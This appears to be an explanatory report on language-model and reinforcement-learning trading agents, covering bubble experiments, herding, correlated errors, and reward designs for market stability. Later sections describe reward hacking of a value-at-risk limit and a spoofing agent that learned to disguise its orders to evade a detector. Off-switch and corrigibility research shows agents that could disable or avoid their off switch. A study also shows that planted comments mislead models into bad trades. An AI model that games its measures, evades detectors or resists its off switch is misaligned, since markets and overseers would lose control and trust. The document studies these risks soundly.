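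### A share that is always worth 14

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui adapted a 1988 experiment in which people trading a share of known value produced bubbles. Their market has 20 agents, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares. After three practice periods, the agents trade for 20 periods. In each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal odds, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters redeem every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout, and the prompt includes this calculation.

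Suppose an agent pays 20 for a share with ten periods left and holds it to the end. It will finish with about 23 on average from the dividends, the interest on them and the redemption, but keeping the 20 in cash would have left it with about 33. Paying 20 makes sense only if the agent expects to sell the share at a higher price.

Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. The table shows the typical gap between price and value for nine of the models, calculated as the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

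| Model | Gap when trading only with copies of itself | Gap in markets shared with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. But six of the 14 models stayed within about 0.6 of the right price when trading with their own copies, so not all language-model traders produce bubbles. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are the same size and from the same family, yet one produced the worst mispricing in the study and the other almost none. A firm that replaced one version with the next could change how its traders affect the market without changing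 their objective.

Models that traded steadily did not always stabilise the others' trading. Agents in this market can't sell short, so one that values shares below the market price can sell only those it has. This may be why 12 sensible traders couldn't always keep the price down.

The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. When the price had risen by 10% in the latest period, agents forecast a return about 1.2 percentage points higher for the next period and about 4.4 points higher over the next ten. The share's value was constant at 14, so a price rise above that should have led them to expect a fall. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. But they were about 4 percentage points more likely to sell a share once its price was above what they had paid, a tendency many people have too.

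Each agent kept notes on its plans and what it had learned, and another language model scored the notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 kinds of reasoning. The score for buying to resell at a higher price was about 0.2 higher when the share was overpriced. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents often knew about the overpricing and bought anyway. The notes predicted the agents' later trades, but that doesn't prove that the written reasons caused those trades.

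### Instructions that changed the size of the bubble

Ouyang and Sui then wrote extra instructions for each kind of reasoning, one encouraging it and one discouraging it. They gave every agent in a market the same instruction. Without an extra instruction, the average price was 16.96.

| Kind of reasoning | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
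| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Projecting past price changes forward | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

These figures are almost certainly average prices. The paper describes them as scores for the reasoning, but those scores cannot exceed 1.

All 20 instructions that discouraged a bias lowered the average price, nine of them by a statistically clear amount. The most effective removed about three-quarters of the overpricing. Encouraging the belief that "this time is different" nearly tripled the overpricing. The instruction that brought the average closest to 14 encouraged a bias, the fear of losses, but the price could still have swung above and below 14.

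These results show that a few sentences in a prompt can change how a whole market of language models behaves. The experiment made this unusually easy, because the share's value was constant and the agents knew it. The instruction against following trends told them to prioritise that value, which no prompt could supply in a real market. The models are also a year or more behind current ones, and it is risky to assume that newer models would respond in the same way, given the differences between versions in the first table.

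### Different models and different strategies

Results from other experiments differ on how readily language models create bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a similar market, but their agents did not reliably produce the large bubbles that people do. The agents also varied less in strategy than human traders.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where the agents only forecast prices. Six agents take part for 50 periods. An asset pays an average dividend of 3 and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 60. The price in each period depends on the average forecast for the next one:

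price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The asset's true value is 60, and the price is 60 if all six agents forecast that, but about 98 if they all forecast 100. Each agent earns up to 1,300 per period, minus a penalty that grows with the square of its forecast error. Agents that all kept forecasting 100 would be wrong by only about 2 and would each earn about 1,204, with the price more than 60% too high. If one agent forecast 60 while the others forecast 100, it would be wrong by about 32 and earn nothing. Like the short-horizon traders in Keynes's example, these agents do best by predicting one another's forecasts.

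Some models settled on a price near 60, while others created bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In markets with different models, the same set-up could produce stable prices in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents would have created one on their own.

The more advanced models forecast the asset's value when trading with each other, but followed trends when the other traders did. This could earn them more at the expense of less sophisticated agents while making prices more volatile. A developer who tested such a model only against copies of itself would have seen only its stabilising behaviour. This also makes the fourth premise harder to rely on, since a model's restraint in one market may disappear when its rivals change.

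*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a more realistic simulated stock market, with a persistent order book and partly filled orders. The agents have different trading strategies, which are set by their prompts. Prices sometimes formed bubbles and sometimes reacted too little to changes in value, depending on the mix of agents. In slides on the work, Lopez-Lira reports that the agents follow their instructions even when this loses money, and pursue profit only when told to.

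Because they follow instructions, language-model traders differ from Q-learners, which abandon an action once its recorded value falls low enough. A language model told to hold through a panic might keep holding despite losses that would lead a Q-learner to sell. Likewise, one told to follow trends might keep doing so into a crash.

Making language-model traders less disruptive can also go too far. Vidler found in 2025 that building even a slight aversion to trading into the models stopped all trading in a simulated market. This prevents panic selling, but it leaves no buyers for anyone who needs to sell.

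### Following the crowd

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. A market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

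In one version, the market maker knows that all the traders have signals. After the first purchase, it raises the price to 70. If the second trader has a bad signal, that cancels out the good signal implied by the first purchase, so the trader values the asset at 50 and should sell. Copying earlier trades is never profitable because the price already includes what they revealed.

In another version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has real news, so it raises the price more slowly, to about 58 after two purchases. The next trader knows the news is real. Even with a bad signal, it should value the asset at about 69, so herding is profitable and it should ignore the signal and buy.

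Across the versions, the language models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They traded the same way regardless of their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases they traded against the crowd. In the second version, the models herded too little to maximise their profits. After Hansen and Lee explained when herding would be profitable, the models herded more but still tended to avoid it.

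The models' reasoning depended partly on how their signals were labelled, not only on the mathematics. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models rarely made the choices their signals justified. The choice of colours carried no information about the asset, but people usually associate green with gains and red with losses.

These findings support the hope that language models would make markets less prone to panics driven by imitation. They don't contradict the trend-chasing that Ouyang and Sui found, because the agents in that market all had the same information about the share's value and so had no private signals to follow or ignore. But the herding experiment gave each trader a separate random signal, whereas traders that run the same model and read the same news may not have independent signals. Each could rely entirely on its own analysis and still sell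 at the same moment as the others. Hansen and Lee's study does not cover this problem.

### What the experiments say about longer horizons

None of these experiments compared traders told to look a short way ahead with traders told to look much further ahead, and none included an instruction to protect market stability. They therefore do not directly test the argument for long-term objectives.

The closest evidence comes from the ordinary prompt in *Dissecting AI Trading*, which told agents to maximise their wealth at the end of the 20 periods. The market lasted only those 20 periods, so the agents had no reason to value an early profit above a later one, except for the interest it could earn. Some models still paid far more than 14 for the share, expecting to sell before the price fell.

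It also gave them no reason to protect the market. A crash in period 15 could not close the market, reduce the dividends or prevent the redemption at 14. An informative test would need crashes to cause lasting damage, for example by making some traders leave, and would need to give otherwise identical agents different horizons. The researcher would also need to check whether the agents' trades matched their stated horizons. A model told to "maximise wealth over ten years" might buy cheap shares and hold them, or might equally try to profit from several bubbles.

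### One hundred traders with the same error

Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $100, and 100 agents each estimate its value with a typical error of $10. Each agent buys one share for every dollar it thinks the share is underpriced, or sells one for every dollar it thinks the share is overpriced. If their errors are independent, most of the purchases and sales cancel out, leaving a typical net order of about 100 shares. If the agents are copies that all make the same error, they trade in the same direction, and the typical net order is about 1,000 shares. With a price impact of 1 cent per share, the price moves by $1 in the first case and $10 in the second.

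Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the cases in between. For N agents, each with a typical error of σ, and a correlation of κ between any two agents' errors,

variance of the average error = (1 − κ) · σ²/N + κ · σ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. The next table gives the typical size of the average error when σ is $10.

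| Correlation between errors (κ) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.20 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| 0.1 | $4.40 | $3.30 | $3.20 |
| 0.5 | $7.40 | $7.10 | $7.10 |
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

If agents don't coordinate but their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 of them are less accurate as a group than ten independent agents would be.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market that varied in price, trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared the rest. Averaging across the models left about half of a single model's variance, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.5. More capable models behaved more alike. Two models from the same company were not clearly more alike than two from different companies, so spreading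 traders across several providers might help less than expected.

Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability needs a larger test. Some of the shared behaviour may be sensible, because two good analysts with the same information should often agree. In the redemption game, copies of the same model split between staying and leaving even after reading identical text. Firms would also give their traders different data and instructions, which should lower the correlation further.

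But traders can share a model without their owners choosing the same one. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a system in which four kinds of trading manager delegated research to smaller agents. It reports that all four kinds used the same models for this research, with GPT-5.5 producing about 60% of the recorded steps. Managers that decide in different ways could therefore start from the same mistaken report.

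### A theory of AI adoption and market depth

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use a formal model to ask how such similarity could make large losses worse. Each AI trader's estimate of an asset's value contains an error that all the AI traders share and another that is its own. Their predictions also feed back into what they are trying to predict, partly because developers retrain AI systems on prices that earlier AI trading has influenced. The model multiplies a large loss by

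1/(1 − r), where r = φ · h · β/λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, h is how similar their estimates are, β is the strength of the feedback and λ′ is the price impact of trades. With φ at 0.7, h at 0.6, β at 0.28 and λ′ at 0.5, r is about 0.24, and a loss of $100 million becomes about $131 million. If β is zero, the multiplier is 1 however similar the traders are, so feedback doesn't enlarge the loss, though shared errors still make prices more volatile.

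In the model, price impact (λ′) falls as more institutions adopt AI, because the market maker can partly predict orders that resemble one another. This raises r, so the danger grows faster than adoption. Meng and Chen describe the change as a loss of market depth, one aspect of liquidity, but a lower price impact normally means a deeper market. Their equations support the claim that feedback strengthens as AI spreads, but they don't show that large trades become more expensive.

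Meng and Chen estimate the multiplier at between 1.18 and 1.54, using the quarterly holdings of US institutions. These figures don't measure what language-model traders have done. Meng and Chen infer AI adoption from how similar institutions' holdings have become, which could have other causes, and they acknowledge that they have not isolated the causal effect of the feedback.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a second theoretical work, by two Federal Reserve economists, similarly shows that adding more agents to a system doesn't reduce the risk from a model they all share. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents could come to act alike even without a shared fault, if they defer to one another more when markets are under stress. Their numbers are also illustrative.

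### When the shared view is wrong

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which language models traded alongside noise traders. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's value if they made up a larger share of traders, because they all tended to trade in the right direction.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower estimate. If the share was worth 120 and traded at 100, an agent that believed the comments would value it below 100 and sell. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time,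 compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

Because the comments included an instruction, this experiment tests both obedience to a false source and shared reasoning. Agents told to check such claims might have done better, but making the agents more patient would not have corrected the mistake. If a patient trader and all its copies wrongly value the share at $96, they will all see good reason to sell at $100 and wait for the price to fall.

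## What changing the objective does

A developer could change an agent's objective by making it more patient, penalising it for harming the market, rewarding it according to a group's profits, forbidding certain trades, or leaving it uncertain about what its objective is. These changes have different effects in the predation and manipulation games.

In the predation game, two large traders earn 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if they prey on each other. If only one preys on the other, it earns 5 and its victim earns 0. In the manipulation game, two speculators earn 4 each if both stay in a bubble until the planned date and 2 each if no bubble forms. If one leaves early, it earns 6 and the other earns 0. A regulator worried about crashes would want the traders to hold back and the speculators not to create bubbles.

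To compare the changes, suppose each attack in the predation game does 3 units of harm, the amount a restrained trader loses when its rival preys on it. Suppose each speculator's part in a bubble also does 3 units of harm, 2 to feedback traders and 1 to people who rely on the wrong price.

| Change to the objective | Predation game | Manipulation game |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (ρ) raised from 0.3 to 0.9 | Holding back becomes an equilibrium, and preying remains one | A joint bubble becomes an equilibrium, and no bubble remains one |
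| Charge of more than 2/3 of the harm | Holding back is best whatever the rival does | A joint bubble is worth less than no bubble |
| Reward shared between the two large traders | Holding back is best whatever the rival does | Holding to the planned date is best whatever the other does |
| Fixed limits on conduct | No predation, if the limits can identify it | No bubble, if the limits can identify it |
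| Objective the agent treats as uncertain | The agent asks before preying | The agent asks before joining a bubble |

### Patience compared with a charge for harm

At a ρ of 0.3, a speculator gets a total of 6.9 by leaving the bubble early and 5.7 by always holding, so the scheme fails. At a ρ of 0.9, it gets 24 by leaving early and 40 by holding, so the scheme can last. The same increase in patience allows the traders in the predation game to stop preying on each other. If they do, and the speculators start creating bubbles, harm to the market from predation falls by 6 per period and harm from manipulation rises by 6. The two amounts are equal because of the numbers chosen, but with any payoffs that have this structure, patience makes it easier both to avoid predation and to sustain manipulation.

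A charge for harm changes the agent's reward to

reward = profit − λ · harm

Here λ is the weight the agent gives to harm done to others. Preying on a restrained rival now yields 5 − 3λ, which is less than the 3 from holding back if λ is above 2/3. Holding back is then also better when the rival preys, because it yields 0 while preying yields 1 − 3λ, which is negative. Restraint therefore doesn't depend on the agents meeting again, detecting attacks or threatening to punish them. Mutual predation also stops being an equilibrium, whereas making the agents more patient would not remove it.

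In the manipulation game, the same charge reduces the value of a joint bubble to 4 − 3λ for each speculator. When λ is above 2/3, this is less than the 2 each would earn without a bubble, so even patient speculators have no incentive to sustain one, whatever the value of ρ.

A smaller charge still increases the difference between the two games. The next table shows the case where a speculator who leaves early also pays for its part in the bubble.

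| Weight on harm (λ) | Lowest ρ at which traders can sustain restraint | Lowest ρ at which speculators can sustain a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Above 2/3 | Any | None |

When λ was 0.3, agents with a ρ of 0.5 could sustain restraint but not a bubble. Agents with a ρ of 0.9 could still sustain both.

When an agent bears little of the damage it does, even a small λ can be enough to deter it. In the earlier example of an aggressive sale, the agent gained $2 million, lost $1 million and cost others $49 million. A λ just over 0.02 would make it hold back, but even a discount factor of 1 would not.

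### Sharing the reward

Developers often want agents to cooperate, and an obvious method is to reward each agent with the group's average profit. In the predation game, the average is 3 if both traders hold back, 2.5 if one preys and 1 if both prey. Each trader therefore does best by holding back, even in a single round and with a ρ of 0.

But in the manipulation game, the average reward is 4 if both speculators hold to the planned date, 3 if one leaves early and 2 if both do. Holding to the date, which creates the bubble, is then each speculator's best choice whatever the other does. Sharing the reward removes the temptation to leave early, which was the main obstacle to manipulation.

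In Dou and colleagues' market, too, if two speculators were each paid the average of their profits, they would place the smaller orders that a cartel places. A firm that runs several agents and trains them all on its total profit has already built a small cartel of this kind.

Rewarding the agents for the total profit of everyone in the market doesn't solve the problem. One participant's trading profit is another's loss, so the total is about the same whatever the agents do, and they have nothing to learn from. The shared reward would have to measure something other than profit.

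Vidler and Kaminka (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games*, use the total volume of completed trades. Their agents meet in random pairs, one wanting to sell government bonds and the other to buy them, and each privately chooses how many to offer or request. Instead of sharing the total, each agent receives a difference reward:

difference reward = total volume with the agent − total volume without it

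Suppose a seller offers 80 bonds and a buyer wants 50. Under a rule that allows partial trades, they trade 50. If either agent were absent, no bonds would be traded, so each agent receives a reward of 50. Under this rule, agents trained this way produced more liquidity than agents trained with the other methods tested. Under a stricter rule requiring both numbers to match exactly, they quickly reached a trade success rate of about 70% without communicating.

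This shows that an individual reward can serve a market-wide goal. But the game has no prices, so nobody can destabilise them, and both sides already want to trade as much as they can. Volume is also a poor measure of liquidity in a crisis. During the flash crash, volume rose sharply while buy orders disappeared. High-frequency traders passing contracts among themselves would have earned a large reward for volume.

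### How much harm one agent did

To penalise an agent for harm, someone has to work out how much of the harm it caused. The difference reward does this by comparing the market with what would have happened without the agent, but this works badly in a crash.

Suppose a market can absorb sales of 100 contracts, and the price collapses if traders sell more. If three agents sell 50 each, removing any one of them would have prevented the collapse. Each is therefore responsible for all the harm, and their penalties add up to three times the harm. If four agents sell 50 each, removing any one still leaves sales of 150, and the price collapses anyway. None of them is penalised, because each appears to make no difference when enough others sell.

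A developer could instead divide the harm in proportion to each agent's sales. But then a pension fund that urgently needs cash is penalised at the same rate as a predatory trader selling alongside it. The comparison also depends on how everyone else would have behaved. Researchers can test this by rerunning a simulation, but they can't rerun a real market. Even with records of every E-mini trade, people disagreed about how far one fund's order caused the flash crash.

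The charge must also exclude justified price falls. An agent that discovers a company's fraud and sells the shares should not be penalised for bringing the price closer to what the shares are worth. One way to exclude these falls is to charge only for the part of a fall that later reverses, but this means waiting to see whether the price recovers.

A harm charge has less effect if it is delayed. If a harm of 3 enters the agent's reward 20 decisions after an attack, an agent with a ρ of 0.95 gives it 36% of its original weight, so λ has to be above about 1.9 instead of 0.67 to deter the attack. If the charge arrives after 100 decisions, λ has to be above about 113. The agent must also connect the charge to the right trade, which is difficult if it has placed many other orders since. A harm charge may therefore require a patient agent after all, unless the developer estimates the harm at the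 time of the trade.

An agent can game an estimate used in its objective. Brunnermeier imagines an agent told to maximise its return while keeping value-at-risk low. Value-at-risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on 1% of days, and it doesn't measure how large the losses on those days could be.

Suppose an agent sells insurance against a market crash. It earns $100,000 on a normal day and has a 0.5% chance each day of losing $10 million. Because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days, its value-at-risk at the 1% level shows no loss. Its average profit is $49,500 a day, so an agent maximising return within a value-at-risk limit would sell as much of this insurance as it could. About once in 200 trading days, it would need $10 million quickly, and so would any other agents that had found the same strategy.

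Brunnermeier points out that such an agent optimises the measure it has and need not intend to deceive anyone. AI researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Human traders game measures too, but he notes that they also worry about dismissal or prosecution, which matter to an agent only if its objective includes them.

A measure of harm would have similar gaps. If a developer penalised an agent for price falls in the ten minutes after an order, the agent could trade in ways that delayed the fall until the eleventh minute. If the penalty depended on how many buy orders remained, the agent could place decoy orders and cancel them later. An agent that plans further ahead has more ways to avoid such penalties.

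### Rewards that protect the trader

Developers of market-making agents already add terms other than profit to the reward, mostly to control the firm's own risk. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* found in 2018 that an agent rewarded for profit alone was often unstable in training and performed poorly on new data. Such an agent can earn a lot if it holds a large inventory (stock it has bought but not yet sold) and the price rises, but this is speculation rather than market making.

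One remedy researchers have tested reduces an agent's reward for gains on inventory but counts losses in full. Suppose an agent earns 2 from the gap between its buying and selling prices, and its inventory is equally likely to gain or lose 10. If the developer removes 60% of inventory gains, the agent's reward is 6 after a gain and −8 after a loss. The average is −1, compared with 2 under the ordinary reward, so the agent learns to hold less. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines this method with a penalty that rises steeply as inventory grows.

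Penalties can reduce an agent's profits. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the agent in proportion to its inventory, and reports that this made its profits less variable but lower on average. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to control inventory while keeping profits high, with a penalty that depends on the changing balance between the agent's cash and its inventory. Other researchers penalise the variance of profits, and *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes one such method that handled up to 100 bonds at once.

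These penalties make an agent more cautious, which can harm the market if the agent is a market maker. Suppose an agent earns $5 on every 100 shares it buys and resells, and its reward function deducts $2 for each minute it holds them. In normal trading it resells within a minute and keeps $3. In a falling market, buyers are scarce and reselling takes three minutes. Even without counting losses from the falling price, the $6 deduction exceeds the $5 gain, so the agent stops quoting when sellers most need buyers.

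An inventory penalty can also stop an agent trading in ordinary conditions. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) warns that an agent may learn to avoid the penalty by not quoting at all. Profits from quoting vary from moment to moment, but an agent can reliably keep the penalty at zero by holding no inventory.

An objective can also make an agent deliberately hostile. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) includes a market maker that is rewarded more when its rival earns less. Such an agent might accept a loss to inflict a larger one on its rival, so raising its ρ would make it more willing to spend years driving that rival out of the market.

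*Agent Bazaar* (2026) comes closer to rewarding stability itself, though it simulates a marketplace of competing firms rather than a securities market. Without stabilising firms, most runs ended with one surviving firm charging high and volatile prices. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to run stabilising firms. Over 27 rounds of training, the market's survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2.00. The other firms' survival rate rose from 0% to 68%.

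The result is encouraging because the trained model helped firms that did not share its objective. However, the number of stabilising firms also changed during training, so the before-and-after comparison is confounded. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, did much worse in the stabilising role. More than 80% of firms went bankrupt unless all five in the market were stabilising firms.

### Forbidding the trade

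If a developer could forbid predatory trading and joining bubbles, the bad outcomes would disappear at any discount factor, and the developer would not need to measure harm. But software can only enforce a limit on something it can identify, and a predator's sale looks like any other sale. In practice, firms therefore limit order size, price, total position or losses. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but a loss limit may also force it to sell in a falling market, as in Morris and Shin's model.

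In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tried to teach an agent to avoid spoofing. Spoofing is hard to define in code because each order or cancellation is ordinary on its own.

1. Byrd built a simulated stock market with just over 1,000 traders and added a spoofer. It bought shares, placed further buy orders just below the best price, waited for others to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders.
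2. He cut the traders' activity into sequences of 20 actions and trained neural networks to recognise spoofing. About 85,000 of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer.
3. He replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised profit. It discovered spoofing by itself.
4. He then multiplied the agent's reward from each profitable sale by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the detector's score for the latest 20 actions, from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

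If a spoofed sale earns 100 and has a score of 0.9, the agent's reward is 10. An honest sale that earns 40 and has a score of 0.05 gives a reward of 38, so the agent prefers it. Byrd's agent remained profitable while avoiding spoofing that would have earned more.

This method discourages spoofing but doesn't forbid it. If spoofing earned 500 instead of 100, the reward would be 50 even with a score of 0.9, and the agent would go back to spoofing. The agent could also learn to spoof in a way the detector misses. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making. Byrd trained his own detector on a single hand-written spoofer, so it might fail against a more sophisticated one.

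Hall proposes training agents to respect the rules of the market. He draws on a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model reviews its own answers against a written "constitution" and is trained towards the answers that fit. A flow-analysis agent might otherwise learn to amplify shocks, so regulators or trading venues could require its constitution to include their rule book. Hall isn't sure regulators need to require this, because they already hold trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do. He expects each firm to adapt the rules to its own models.

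Training on the rules would have to continue after the agent started trading. Neural networks can lose old lessons when they learn new ones, so Hall wants managers to keep reinforcing the rules and to update the training whenever an agent's behaviour departs from what regulators intended. He also wants tests of whether the agent values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. Wang and colleagues' disguised spoofer shows why such tests matter, since an agent that has learned only to avoid detection may pass every other check.

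His proposal is sensible for conduct that the rules already cover, but an agent could follow every rule and still do most of the destabilising trading that optimists hope patience would prevent. Selling into a falling market is usually legal, and so is ceasing to quote. Even the rules on spoofing depend on intent. Byrd notes that US guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so if an agent learned to spoof without anyone intending it to, a regulator might not count that as a violation.

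### Leaving the objective incomplete

Every design so far assumes that the developer can say what the agent should pursue or avoid. Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors could influence the objectives of financial firms' AI systems and keep those objectives deliberately incomplete. The agent would treat its stated reward, instructions and training examples as evidence about what it should pursue, and would try to infer the rest from how the regulator and central bank behave.

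His precedent is the international bank rules of 2004, under which banks calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models. He thinks supervisors could vet AI models in a similar way.

The proposal rests on a result from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot's objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always makes the right choice, proposing the action is never worse than taking it immediately, and is better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

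*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel. The example's numbers also work for a trade. Suppose an agent thinks a large sale could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its supervisor, with every value equally likely. Selling immediately is worth 10 on average. If the agent asks first, the supervisor has a 60% chance of approving, and approved sales are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more than selling immediately because it avoids the bad sales, which have a 40% chance of occurring and lose 20 on average.

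An agent like this treats predation and manipulation alike. Preying on a restrained rival and joining a bubble each bring an extra profit of 2 and cause harm of 3. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its supervisor counts the harm in full and a 50% chance that the supervisor cares only about profit. Acting without asking is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 1, so the agent asks in both games. A supervisor who counts the harm refuses both requests.

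The result depends heavily on who the supervisor is. A regulator might refuse, but a manager whose bonus depends on trading profits would approve both. Brunnermeier therefore specifies the preferences of public authorities, although the agent would normally work for the firm.

#### When the agent would not ask

The advantage of asking can be small. If the agent thinks the sale is worth between −10 and 90, selling immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth argues that the agent may also misread the answer. With these numbers, asking becomes the worse choice if the agent mistakes yes for no, and no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Asking is also worse if the delay reduces the sale's value by more than 0.5, and in a fast market a few seconds could reduce it by far more.

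*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly questions the assumptions that the human is rational, that asking for advice has no downside, and that the game happens only once. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. None of these assumptions would hold for a trading agent that makes decisions every second. Asking a human might be practical before the agent adopts a new strategy, but not before each order.

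Brunnermeier sees the same difficulty with requiring people to authorise large trades. Agents that ask too rarely act unchecked when it matters, but if they ask too often, people approve everything without looking. A supervisor who can't understand a trade also approves it blindly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by asking if the human's answer is unrelated to whether the action is good.

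They acknowledge other limits. A robot that is certain what the human wants should defer to the human only if the human never makes mistakes. But making the robot more uncertain than necessary makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. If it can learn about the human's wishes from other sources, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it can and then decide alone. A trading agent would have many such sources, including past enforcement cases and speeches by regulators.

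Neth adds that some agents should avoid information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask for information, because the answer could mislead it. This is a real possibility for trading agents, since many firms would want them to weigh bad outcomes heavily.

I think the most serious objection, raised by Carey (2017) in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is that the agent may be wrong about how its reward works. In his example, the system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a certain harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, it takes an action that costs the human 50, whatever the human tells it. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so using the system loses money on average. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system is confident that the human is wrong.

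When Carey made the system obey the switch automatically, the human could get an average of 0.9. The developer then needed only one small part to work correctly, rather than the whole objective. The non-AI controls that trading firms place between an agent and the market have the same advantage. But these controls can fail too. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty system found a way to avoid the situations in which the switch worked.

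Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes giving the agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping its off switch usable come before truthfulness and avoiding large side effects, and the task comes last. No amount of trading profit could then outweigh a failure to defer. The developer would still have to define what counts as a large side effect, which is as hard as measuring harm to the market.

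Switching off a trading agent may do harm, whereas the off-switch game always gives this action a value of 0. Brunnermeier warns that suddenly stopping AI traders could leave hedges half finished, set off margin calls and remove much of the market's liquidity. A supervisor may therefore hesitate to switch off an agent that is behaving badly, and an agent that understood this would learn less from being left on.

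### The objective given and the objective learned

Training may produce an agent that pursues something other than the objective its developers chose. Brunnermeier imagines a trading agent trained to maximise risk-adjusted return on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain value when rates fall, so holding them would have paid well throughout its training. The agent may learn to hold long-dated bonds rather than to seek the best return.

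An agent that seeks the best return and one that has learned to hold long-dated bonds would behave the same way on the training data. When rates start to rise, the first would sell its bonds and the second would keep them. If rates rose from 4% to 5%, a 20-year bond paying 4% a year would lose about 12% of its value. Brunnermeier calls a gap between the training objective and what the agent learned to pursue inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is a gap between the training objective and what the developer wanted, as in the value-at-risk example.

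The same could happen with restraint. Suppose a developer gives an agent a one-year horizon and trains it on a period in which every sharp fall in share prices reversed within months. The agent learns to buy after falls and looks like the stabilising trader that optimists expect. It may have learned to compare the price with future profits, or only to buy whatever has fallen. It would behave the same either way until a price fell for a good reason and stayed down. If it had learned only to buy after falls, it would keep buying, and if it was using borrowed money, its lenders might eventually force it to sell everything.

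A simple Q-learner has no learned objective apart from its table, and it is unclear whether a neural network trained to trade would have one. But either can carry a habit from training into a market where the habit no longer serves the objective the developer set. Raising ρ or adding a harm charge changes only that objective. To find out what the agent learned, the developer has to test it in markets where the habits it might have learned would lead to different trades, such as one where rates are rising or price falls never reverse.

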